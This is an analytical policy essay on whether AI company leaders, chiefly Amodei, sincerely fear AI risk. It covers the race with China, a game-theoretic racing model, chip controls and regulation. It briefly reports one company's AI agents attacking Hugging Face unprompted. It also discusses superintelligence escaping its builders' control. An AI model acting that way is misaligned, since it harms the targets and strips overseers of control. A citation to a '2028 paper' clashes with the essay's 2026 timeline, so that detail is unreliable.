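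Anthropic's lead also explains some of its own conduct, though in a less cynical way than critics suggest. In February the company had said, in effect, that it would pause only from a position of strength. If it believed in November that it was well ahead, its policy already allowed for the delay. If its lead was only the few months that Amodei described, it accepted a disadvantage that the policy did not require. A company interested only in keeping its position would have waited for the others to slow down first, and at least one of them showed no sign of doing so. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, although Hassabis had supported pacing in September. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argued that the United States could slow down alone and probably still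 keep its lead over China, in which case slowing down would harm the country less than it would harm Anthropic.

Politics may also have influenced the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that Amodei published it shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, when a federal law would have a better chance. This timing fits the feasibility explanation, but the September essay doesn't, because Amodei called for a slowdown while Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed the idea. The new Congress will make it harder to support rules only in principle, because once a bill with a real power to stop training is moving towards a vote, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide whether to support it, oppose it or ask for changes.

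## Whether a race-based strategy justifies the asymmetry

Amodei has offered the fullest defence of treating China differently from American companies. An early version appears in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he described an "entente strategy", a phrase that was also the title of a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

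That passage does not mention using the lead for caution. Amodei added this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He wrote that denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years and give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that the coalition also coordinate its members' safety rules. Put together, these passages give an argument with six premises:

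1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power, so a country that falls years behind will be at the mercy of one that is ahead.
2. Authoritarian governments would use such a lead to dominate other countries and make repression permanent, which would be far worse than a lead for democracies.
3. Nobody can at present make China stop, so if democracies stop alone, China will overtake them.
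4. Democracies can slow China by a few years if they deny it chips and chipmaking machines.
5. This gives democracies a lead, and they can use the time to build AI more carefully and still be first.
6. Common laws and standards can keep companies in democracies from using up that time in a race against each other.

The conclusion is that democracies should restrict China's access to chips and regulate their own companies. People who cite the race with China often leave out the sixth premise, but Amodei included it. In a passage of the January essay that Lockwood quotes in his online notes, Amodei wrote that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on controlling their models, and that "the only solution is legislation". With that premise included, the strategy calls for limits on both sides, though different ones.

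### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model that helps explain the fifth premise. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

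Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

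If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its expected payoff just below *s* − Δ too. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without the runner-up gaining anything by taking more risk.

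Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.4 ahead. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.1, the same as accepting defeat (0.5 × 0.2). If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would take that risk, because accepting defeat would be worth only 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2).

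| Leader's gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent, which is the effect Amodei hopes chip controls will have. But halving the enmity reduces the chance by the same amount. Only the runner-up's enmity matters in this calculation, because the leader has to worry about how desperate the runner-up is to avoid losing.

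In the model, the leader always uses its lead for safety, because it knows the exact risk of disaster and has no other use for the lead. A real company could use it to win customers or train a larger model. It could also underestimate the danger and believe it was already careful enough. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic wrote that America's task was largely to "avoid squandering our advantage", meaning not helping China to catch up. But as far as safety is concerned, the advantage is also squandered if nobody uses it to be more cautious.

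The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and negotiation, and its teams race only once. It assumes that everyone can tell who is ahead and by how much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "lead" has no single meaning in AI, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories and drones. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, but nobody can apply that rule without deciding which lead to measure.

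### The nearest competitor is American

In this model, the leader's safety level is limited by its lead over its closest competitor, which for an American frontier developer is usually another American company. Suppose that two American companies have capabilities of 1 and 0.9, a Chinese company has 0.6, and enmity among all three is 0.8. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is just 0.125. If chip controls reduce the Chinese company's capability to 0.2, the leader's safety level stays at 0.125, because the other American company is as close as before.

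Suppose a law holds both American companies to the same safety level. Without chip controls, the law could require a level of at most 0.5 before the Chinese company found it worthwhile to overtake them. With the controls, it could require complete safety. In this example, the controls don't improve safety unless the law is also in place, and they double the safety level the law can require. The example exaggerates the need for the law if American companies mind losing to each other less than losing to China, because they would then take more care voluntarily. Still, it shows why Amodei's sixth premise is necessary to his conclusion.

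More competitors also make the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing how capable the teams are can increase the danger. With two teams in the same conditions, the chance of disaster is only 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know it is close behind has less reason to take risks. OpenAI's plan to publish measurements of its progress could therefore intensify competition without an accompanying agreement. But they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and companies could hardly keep to a limit that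 nobody could measure.

### What the strategy can justify

The strategy supports chip controls if they slow China down and Americans use some of the time gained for safety. It also supports pauses that depend on the size of the lead, because a pause longer than the lead would put China in front. A six-month lead allows six months of delay once, but not every year, unless the controls keep extending the lead. The strategy gives weaker support to the condition Anthropic adopted in February, which made a pause depend on its lead over competitors in general. Amodei's argument concerns the lead over China, and he wants laws to deal with American competitors.

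Companies' resistance to domestic safety rules is harder to defend on these grounds, because most of the rules they have resisted would barely shorten the lead. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before Trump approved the H200 sales, estimates the cost of testing and disclosure under laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work at higher salaries. If the company's next model cost $25 billion to train, the tests would add 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent in total. He added another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners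 might ask for next, such as outside audits. He estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, so the rules would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times.

His arithmetic is right. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of about 20 months, and a 2 per cent increase in costs sets a developer back by about five days. In 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models looked more like several months. But even if the lead were only six months, five days would be about 3 per cent of it.

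But the result depends heavily on the training budget, and Alexander's range for GPT-6, $25 billion to $75 billion, was a guess. For a model that costs $1 billion, the same tests would add 2.5 per cent, and if the other costs were again nine times those of the tests, the total would be 25 per cent. That would cut a tenfold advantage to eightfold, a loss of about two months. A company with a small budget could reasonably complain, which is a reason for the thresholds that exempt such companies.

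Alexander compares how safety rules and chip sales to China would affect America's lead. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large licensed sales would cut that to about 2 times as much. On Amodei's trend, a fall from 10 to 2 would shorten America's lead by about 14 months, while an end to smuggling could eventually add 10 months. Beijing's import restrictions have since kept sales far below the projected level. But the comparison still shows that a company or official whose real concern is the race should care most about chip controls. Alexander points out that David Sacks, the White House adviser, cited the race to oppose safety rules while working to dismantle chip controls.

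He also concedes that heavier rules could change the result. If ten rules each raised training costs by 10 per cent, training would cost about 2.6 times as much, and the American advantage would fall below fourfold. Rules that apply to every hospital or small business that uses AI could do more damage than a test at five large companies, because China is counting on putting its models to use faster. Once China can make enough chips of its own, which he expects by about 2035, America will have less room for delay.

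Some of the rules proposed in late 2026 would slow developers more. On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next. He put the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months, so a single wait could use up between a sixth and a half of it if all other progress stopped. The actual loss would be smaller because other research could continue. The strategy can support such a wait while the lead lasts, or if China accepts one too, whereas it can support a delay of a few days for a safety test under almost any conditions.

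Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raises a different objection that Alexander's figures don't resolve. He thinks a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. In his view, Amodei's September plan threatens both. Open-weight developers could not comply with a rule that officials must be able to withdraw a model, even if testing cost little. He reports that people downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, three billion times in six months.

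That is a real drawback of making every release reversible. It would matter less under a rule that required testing open-weight models before release and left the harmless ones unrestricted, as Amodei has proposed. A law that required only testing and disclosure would not raise the problem. Companies can also have good reasons to oppose a rule that would burden them little if they think it won't work, and Amodei gave reasons of this kind in 2024. But those reasons concern the rule's design, and they would be equally good or bad if China had no AI companies.

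### How a large lead could provoke a war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions they think motivate a race: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then ask what China would do if it saw that America was about to win.

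On these assumptions, China would have good reason to stop the American project by force. Nuclear deterrence works because no country can destroy all of another's weapons before they are launched, and superintelligence might make that possible. A Chinese government that feared this could attack American data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War, as the kind of statement that would alarm Beijing.

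They see three ways a country could race without running this risk. It might keep the project secret, or its adversaries might not understand what was at stake or might think they could still win. A country with a large and obvious lead has none of these protections. In the racing model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but here it gives the runner-up more reason to attack. Bauschard similarly writes that a lead Americans see as a cushion could look to China "like a closing window".

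*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and go to war expecting to win. A country that thought it was falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

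A defender of the strategy can reply that the military advantage would probably not be so sudden or complete. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that if AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. But this reply weakens the case for racing. If a rival's lead wouldn't be decisive, America has less to fear from slowing down. The strategy is most attractive if a lead of a year or two is enough to dominate the world, but in that case China would also have the most reason to prevent America from gaining one.

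Their argument is weaker against chip controls. They say the United States can keep its older policy of staying ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. A government could deny China advanced chips and still slow its own companies down, though Beijing might not believe it was doing so.

### Whether containment rules out an agreement

Arguments for racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best if it races while the other holds back. Promises of restraint are unreliable in that case, because each country would gain by breaking them. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. If winning could bring war or a machine that nobody controls, both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

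Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 1. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* to it and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. With these values, neither country has to be certain that the other will hold back, so imperfect inspections might be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

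Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected. They wrote that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. But by 2026 the most capable models were commercial products, and companies trained them in the same data centres that served their customers. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a treaty stopped America and China from building more powerful AI, China could keep improving its chip industry and would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. A fair agreement would also have to cover chips or compensate America in some other way.

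In a trust dilemma, talk of a race can help to cause one, because it makes each side more likely to expect the other to race. Rendall and colleagues write that belief in a race has taken hold in the United States, although China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2026 chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and, with three colleagues, has described technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Zuckerberg, who had not signed the extinction statement. In August 2026 he stated the asymmetry plainly, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

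Alexander, who favours chip controls, also doubts that China is racing to superintelligence. He thinks its leaders are content to stay a year or two behind and focus on putting AI into robots, drones and factories. Amodei's case could still hold, because if China follows that closely, it will have powerful AI soon after America does, whatever it intends now. But if China isn't racing, America can slow down more before it loses the lead, and companies have less reason to cite China when they oppose rules at home.

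Critics also fear that chip controls will spoil the cooperation that a global slowdown requires. In the racing model, the controls would then increase both the lead and China's enmity. If the lead rose from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, making a disaster more likely. Nobody knows the real values, but Beijing's dismissal of Amodei's September essay as a Cold War plan suggests that the controls do increase enmity.

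Amodei answers that the coalition would offer rewards as well as threats. In the model's terms, an offer to share AI's medical and economic benefits lowers the enmity, since a country that loses the race still benefits. But China's government could hardly meet the coalition's condition on AI-powered repression without changing how it rules. It would be easier for China to accept a narrower agreement to slow down together, which Amodei proposed in September.

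Anthropic also argues that China would be more willing to negotiate if it were far behind, because it would have less hope of winning. The argument has some merit, but a government that far behind may also refuse to sign anything that makes its inferiority permanent. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents while the chip controls were in force, so controls do not prevent all cooperation. But the hotline requires neither side to slow down. A real test of Anthropic's argument would be whether Washington could trade some relief from the controls for limits that both sides could verify. Amodei has not proposed such a trade.

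### The danger from one's own system

The race-based strategy protects Americans from an AI that obeys the Chinese government, but Americans could also lose control of an AI that an American company built. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat a superpower's army should also expect it to defeat the country that built it, if it escaped. They add that a decisive advantage would require extremely fast progress, and that developers are most likely to lose control when progress is that fast. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls Amodei's plan contrary to America's security interests, whatever one's political preferences.

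Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that the AI will be an obedient weapon. In the September essay, Amodei said that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet he wrote that essay partly because an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. His comparison may still be right, because Chinese companies might be even less careful, but the attack makes it hard to claim that American companies have the risk under control.

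In the racing model, the risk a team will accept depends heavily on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with disaster. A team with an enmity of 0.8 gets a payoff of only 0.2 if a perfectly safe rival wins, so it would rather win the race even with a 79 per cent chance of disaster. A team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of disaster, or up to 65 per cent if the rival's own chance of success were only one half. People who think extinction would be much worse than Chinese dominance should therefore accept far smaller risks to stay ahead, unless they are sure that China would be reckless.

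Amodei has not put numbers on this choice. In January he wrote that AI turning against people was a real risk, though not inevitable, or even probable from first principles. He also recognised that the need to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of autocracies. At that time he considered it "fundamentally untenable" to slow the technology substantially and expected at most a slight moderation, but by September he was asking companies to slow down.

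Even if the system stayed under control, it would be dangerous, because whoever commanded it could also dominate people at home. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend, especially if the government built it hastily and in secret. Amodei shares this worry, and in June he proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, limits on the government's use of purchased personal data, and stronger checks on AI companies, including his own. These measures would restrict the American side without shortening its lead much.

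The best defence of the strategy against all these objections is that somebody will build powerful AI, and that the side with more time can build it more safely. This defence works only if the leading side uses the extra time to make AI safer. If American companies took no more care than Chinese ones would, an American lead might protect people from a Chinese dictatorship, but it would not protect them from extinction.

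## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they show about sincerity

Whether American companies would use a lead to be more cautious depends partly on whether their leaders believe their own warnings. The five companies have behaved very differently.

### The companies compared

| Company | Limits backed on rivals | Limits backed on itself | Limits opposed or softened | What the positions cost it |
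|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chip controls on China (2025–26); action against distillation (2026) | SB 53 (2025); outside testing and a power to block releases (June 2026); a power to stop training (November 2026) | SB 1047's powers to act before harm (July 2024); its own pledge to pause (February 2026) | Limits on rivals: quarrels with Nvidia and the White House. Limits on itself: little for SB 53, more for the six-week delay it chose in November 2026. Opposition: criticism |
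| OpenAI | Bans on Huawei chips and perhaps on Chinese models in allied data centres (March 2025); complaint about distillation (February 2026) | Licensing (May 2023); national rules (September 2026); agreed capability limits (November 2026) | SB 1047 (August 2024); state rules on frontier model security (March 2025); SB 53's separate duties (August 2025) | Limits on rivals: almost nothing. Limits on itself: nothing until others act, though its own training pauses had a cost it did not quantify. Opposition: criticism |
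| Google | Better enforcement of chip controls (March 2025) | A standards body (July 2026); pacing in principle (September 2026) | SB 1047 (2024); state laws and "regulatory checkpoints" (March 2025) | Limits on rivals: some cloud business, which it tried to protect. Limits on itself: nothing yet. Opposition: little |
| Meta | A general call to "slow geopolitical rivals" (August 2026) | The voluntary White House accord (September 2026) | SB 1047 (June 2024); a ban on Chinese models (July 2026) | Limits on rivals and on itself: almost nothing. Opposition: election spending, and continued competition from cheap Chinese models |
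| xAI | None in these cases | SB 1047 (August 2024); the White House accord (September 2026) | "Premature restrictions" on open models (July 2026) | SB 1047: possible compliance costs. Other positions: almost nothing |

These companies take different positions on AI policy. In August 2024 Musk urged California to pass SB 1047 and Amodei thought it was probably worth having, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only one of the five that refused to sign the open-weights letter. They also disagree about China. Amodei wants tight chip controls, Altman doubted in August 2025 that such controls work, and Zuckerberg opposed a ban on Chinese models. Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both signed the White House accord in September 2026, but Parekh notes that they disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

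Across the cases, officials could impose most of the limits on Chinese rivals by regulation, while most of the limits that companies backed for themselves needed an act of Congress or a competitor's agreement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) said it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. California's bills are better evidence on this than most of the cases, because each needed only the governor's signature. Three of the five companies opposed SB 1047, and only Anthropic is on record as endorsing SB 53 before it became law.

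The charge of asymmetry fits OpenAI best, and only from March to August 2025, when it asked for bans on Chinese products and relief from American rules at the same time. It fits Anthropic less well and hardly fits xAI at all.

### Why backing limits on rivals says little about belief

An AI chief executive's support for chip controls on China is almost no evidence of whether he sincerely fears that his company's models could kill everyone or only wants to sell more of them. He would probably support the controls in either case, because they could give him more time for safety work and also weaken his competitors.

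Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. An act is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to do it than people who don't. The example below uses invented numbers and starts from an even chance that the leader believes in the danger.

| What the leader does | Chance if he believes | Chance if he doesn't | Chance that he believes, given what he did |
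|---|---|---|---|
| Backs chip controls on China | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Delays his own models while rivals carry on | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Makes no such delay | 70% | 95% | 42% |

The delay raises the estimate from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86. It is a costly signal, an act that someone without the belief would find too expensive to imitate. Supporting chip controls, even ten times, leaves the estimate at 0.5.

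The absence of a costly act is weaker evidence than its presence. Most sincere leaders in this example don't delay, perhaps because they think a rival would overtake them, so carrying on as usual lowers the probability that a leader is sincere only from 50 to 42 per cent. A company's normal business conduct therefore doesn't show that its warnings are insincere.

The result also depends on how expensive the act is. If the company has just raised a lot of money and can easily afford to wait, an unbelieving leader might delay 15 per cent of the time instead of 5. The same delay would then raise the estimate only to 67 per cent.

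A sacrifice isn't enough to show that a leader sincerely holds a particular belief, because he may have made it because of a different one. Anthropic gave up revenue when it cut off Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, and Amodei angered the White House and an investor by attacking the H200 sales. Those acts are good evidence that he fears a powerful Chinese government. But someone with that fear would have done the same even if he thought his own models were perfectly safe, so the acts are weak evidence of whether Amodei expects to lose control of Claude.

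### The most telling acts

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next models by at least six weeks is the best evidence of its sincerity. It announced the delay on 30 November 2026 without waiting for any competitor, although money from its recent share sale made the delay easier to afford. Its 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one is a smaller step, though Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

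On the same day, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators stop Anthropic's own training. Such requests usually carry little risk because Congress may never act on them, but Amodei knew what officials could do with this kind of power. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had taken Anthropic's best product off the market with a private letter. If Congress passed the law in 2027, Trump's officials would be the first to use it. Amodei could have asked for something less risky if he had wanted only to look responsible.

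His letter to Governor Newsom in August 2024 is also some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could have stayed silent while Newsom was deciding whether to veto SB 1047. Musk's post in favor of the bill is weaker evidence, since xAI did little else to support binding rules.

OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 after security failures, so a company with no fear of extinction might have done the same. Its motive for postponing a stock market listing is harder to judge. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to an Axios report reproduced in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Postponing a listing can be a real sacrifice, but Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) put OpenAI's expected loss for the year at about $14 billion,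 which is another reason not to open its accounts to investors.

An act is evidence against a leader's sincerity when someone who believed the warning would have had little reason to do it. OpenAI's letter of March 2025 is the clearest example. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that powerful models needed licences, and a short mandatory test would have delayed OpenAI only slightly in the race with China. Yet in the letter, Lehane asked for protection from state rules and offered no binding duty in exchange. Google's complaint that month about "disproportionate attention to the risks" is also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's signature on the extinction statement, although Hassabis may not have written the complaint.

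The evidence against Anthropic is more ambiguous. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, but a sincere leader might agree that stopping alone is useless if a less careful company is right behind. In July 2024 it asked California to give up most of the state's power to act before a disaster, but the company had a respectable argument that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Officials say it refused to hold back Fable 5 in June 2026, but outsiders don't know how good the officials' evidence of danger was by then.

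METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported this alongside Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The article appeared in early November, before he announced the delay, so it doesn't show that he ignored his own advice.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A moral motive and a profitable one can support the same rule. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, described this in 1983 with the example of laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the legal shops have to close. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, while the bootleggers quietly benefit.

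The bootleggers' profits don't prove that the Baptists are lying or that Sunday drinking is harmless. In Yandle's example the two groups are separate, but a frontier developer can be both. Amodei may want chip controls because he fears the Chinese government, and he may also benefit when Chinese competitors run short of chips.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, also writing in 1983, explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Competitors whose costs rise enough raise prices or sell less, and the company can gain more from the weaker competition than it spends on compliance. Chip controls are a clear example, because they raise Chinese developers' costs and hardly affect an American developer's.

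Domestic testing rules are less simple because their burden depends on a company's size. Suppose a rule costs every developer it covers $25 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $600 million would spend about 4 per cent. A company below a $500 million revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would pay nothing. Such a rule would give the largest developers an advantage over medium-sized ones but not over start-ups, at least until the start-ups' revenue reached the threshold.

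Amodei made a similar argument in a post on X on 15 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks had criticized him on a podcast, where Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture". Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones. He pointed out that SB 53 and SB 1047 both exempted companies below a certain size, and that Anthropic wanted stricter tests for the best models than for less capable ones. He added that fair institutions can spread power more widely, much as a court protects weak people better than a mob does.

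His description of Anthropic as "ambivalent" about SB 1047 is fair for August 2024 but generous for July, when the company said it would not support the bill without major changes. His broader claim about small companies is mostly right for the laws he named. But a revenue-based exemption doesn't help Meta, and Townhall considered Meta's open-weight models, which no one can recall after release, the most exposed to the kind of rules Amodei favored.

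Amodei was less consistent about pacing. In August he wrote that slowing only the best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". Four weeks later he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if they describe different rules. A limit on the leaders alone would let the others catch up, while a limit on everyone would preserve the companies' current ranking. A lawmaker who wants to know how much the bootlegger's motive shaped a pacing bill should check which kind of limit it contains.

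Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability. It argued that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of an audit, whereas the cost of liability grows with the harm its products do. That was a good objection at the time, but in November Amodei proposed that obeying the law should not shield a careless company from liability. This proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to burden only his competitors.

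### Whether the leaders believe the danger

Sincerity covers two questions, whether a leader holds the belief he states and whether it drives his conduct. A third question is whether the policy he recommends is right, and the answer may have nothing to do with his motives. Critics often switch between these questions without noticing.

Chinese state media have made the bluntest accusation about motive. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes several Chinese experts on Amodei's September essay. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people think its technology will decide the future of civilization. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted restrictions because cheap Chinese open-source models threatened Anthropic's business.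 These are plausible motives for limits on China, but they don't explain why Amodei also asked for limits on Anthropic. Liu also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Other accusers have had interests of their own. When Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune. Meta had built much of its strategy on the open models that LeCun was defending. Having an interest doesn't make either LeCun or Amodei wrong.

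Better evidence about what AI developers believe came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect more alarm in public than in private.

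Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Townhall noted that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about him 18 minutes before his own post, and that he had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor. This shows that someone planned the publicity, but not that Coxon invented what his colleagues had told him.

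Two senior colleagues who stayed supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few customers or investors would be reassured that a product's makers don't know how to control its successors, even if exaggerating the product's power might help to sell it. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising advanced models, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

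This evidence concerns Anthropic far more than the other companies. People who fear AI may also be more likely to apply there, so its staff aren't a representative sample of the industry. Alberto points out that Amodei was calling for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any. AP reports that in 2025 he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. There is much less evidence about Altman's private beliefs. He, Musk and Hassabis all supported the September essay within nine hours, but this required no sacrifice from them and adds little to the evidence.

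### Whether the belief changes what they do

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He describes the September plan as proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise if they get in its way.

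Events have supported some of this. Anthropic had already revised its pause pledge in February, and it went public in November. But a listing is an imperfect test of fear, because selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous, even if shareholders later press the company to hurry. That test would make Altman, who postponed his company's listing, look more worried than Amodei, yet Karpf trusts Altman much less. The November delay also gave Anthropic's competitors six weeks to catch up, which is hard to see as a benefit to the company.

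Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the AI industry to regulate itself. In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this proposal as going further than Trump's executive order. However, the September plan, which Karpf was responding to, did rely heavily on voluntary steps.

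A subtler difficulty is that Amodei's theory of how to reduce the danger, which he calls the "Race to the Top", gives him a reason to compete hard. The theory is that Anthropic adopts a careful practice, candidates and customers choose the company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing them. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which practice won them over. The effect is stronger if Anthropic is in the lead, but he acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

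If he is right, a sincere leader and an ambitious one would both try to win, so most of Anthropic's ordinary conduct is no better evidence of sincerity than its support for chip controls. The theory also makes self-deception easy, because a leader can count almost any commercial success as a contribution to safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and those are the occasions when his beliefs can be distinguished from his company's interests.

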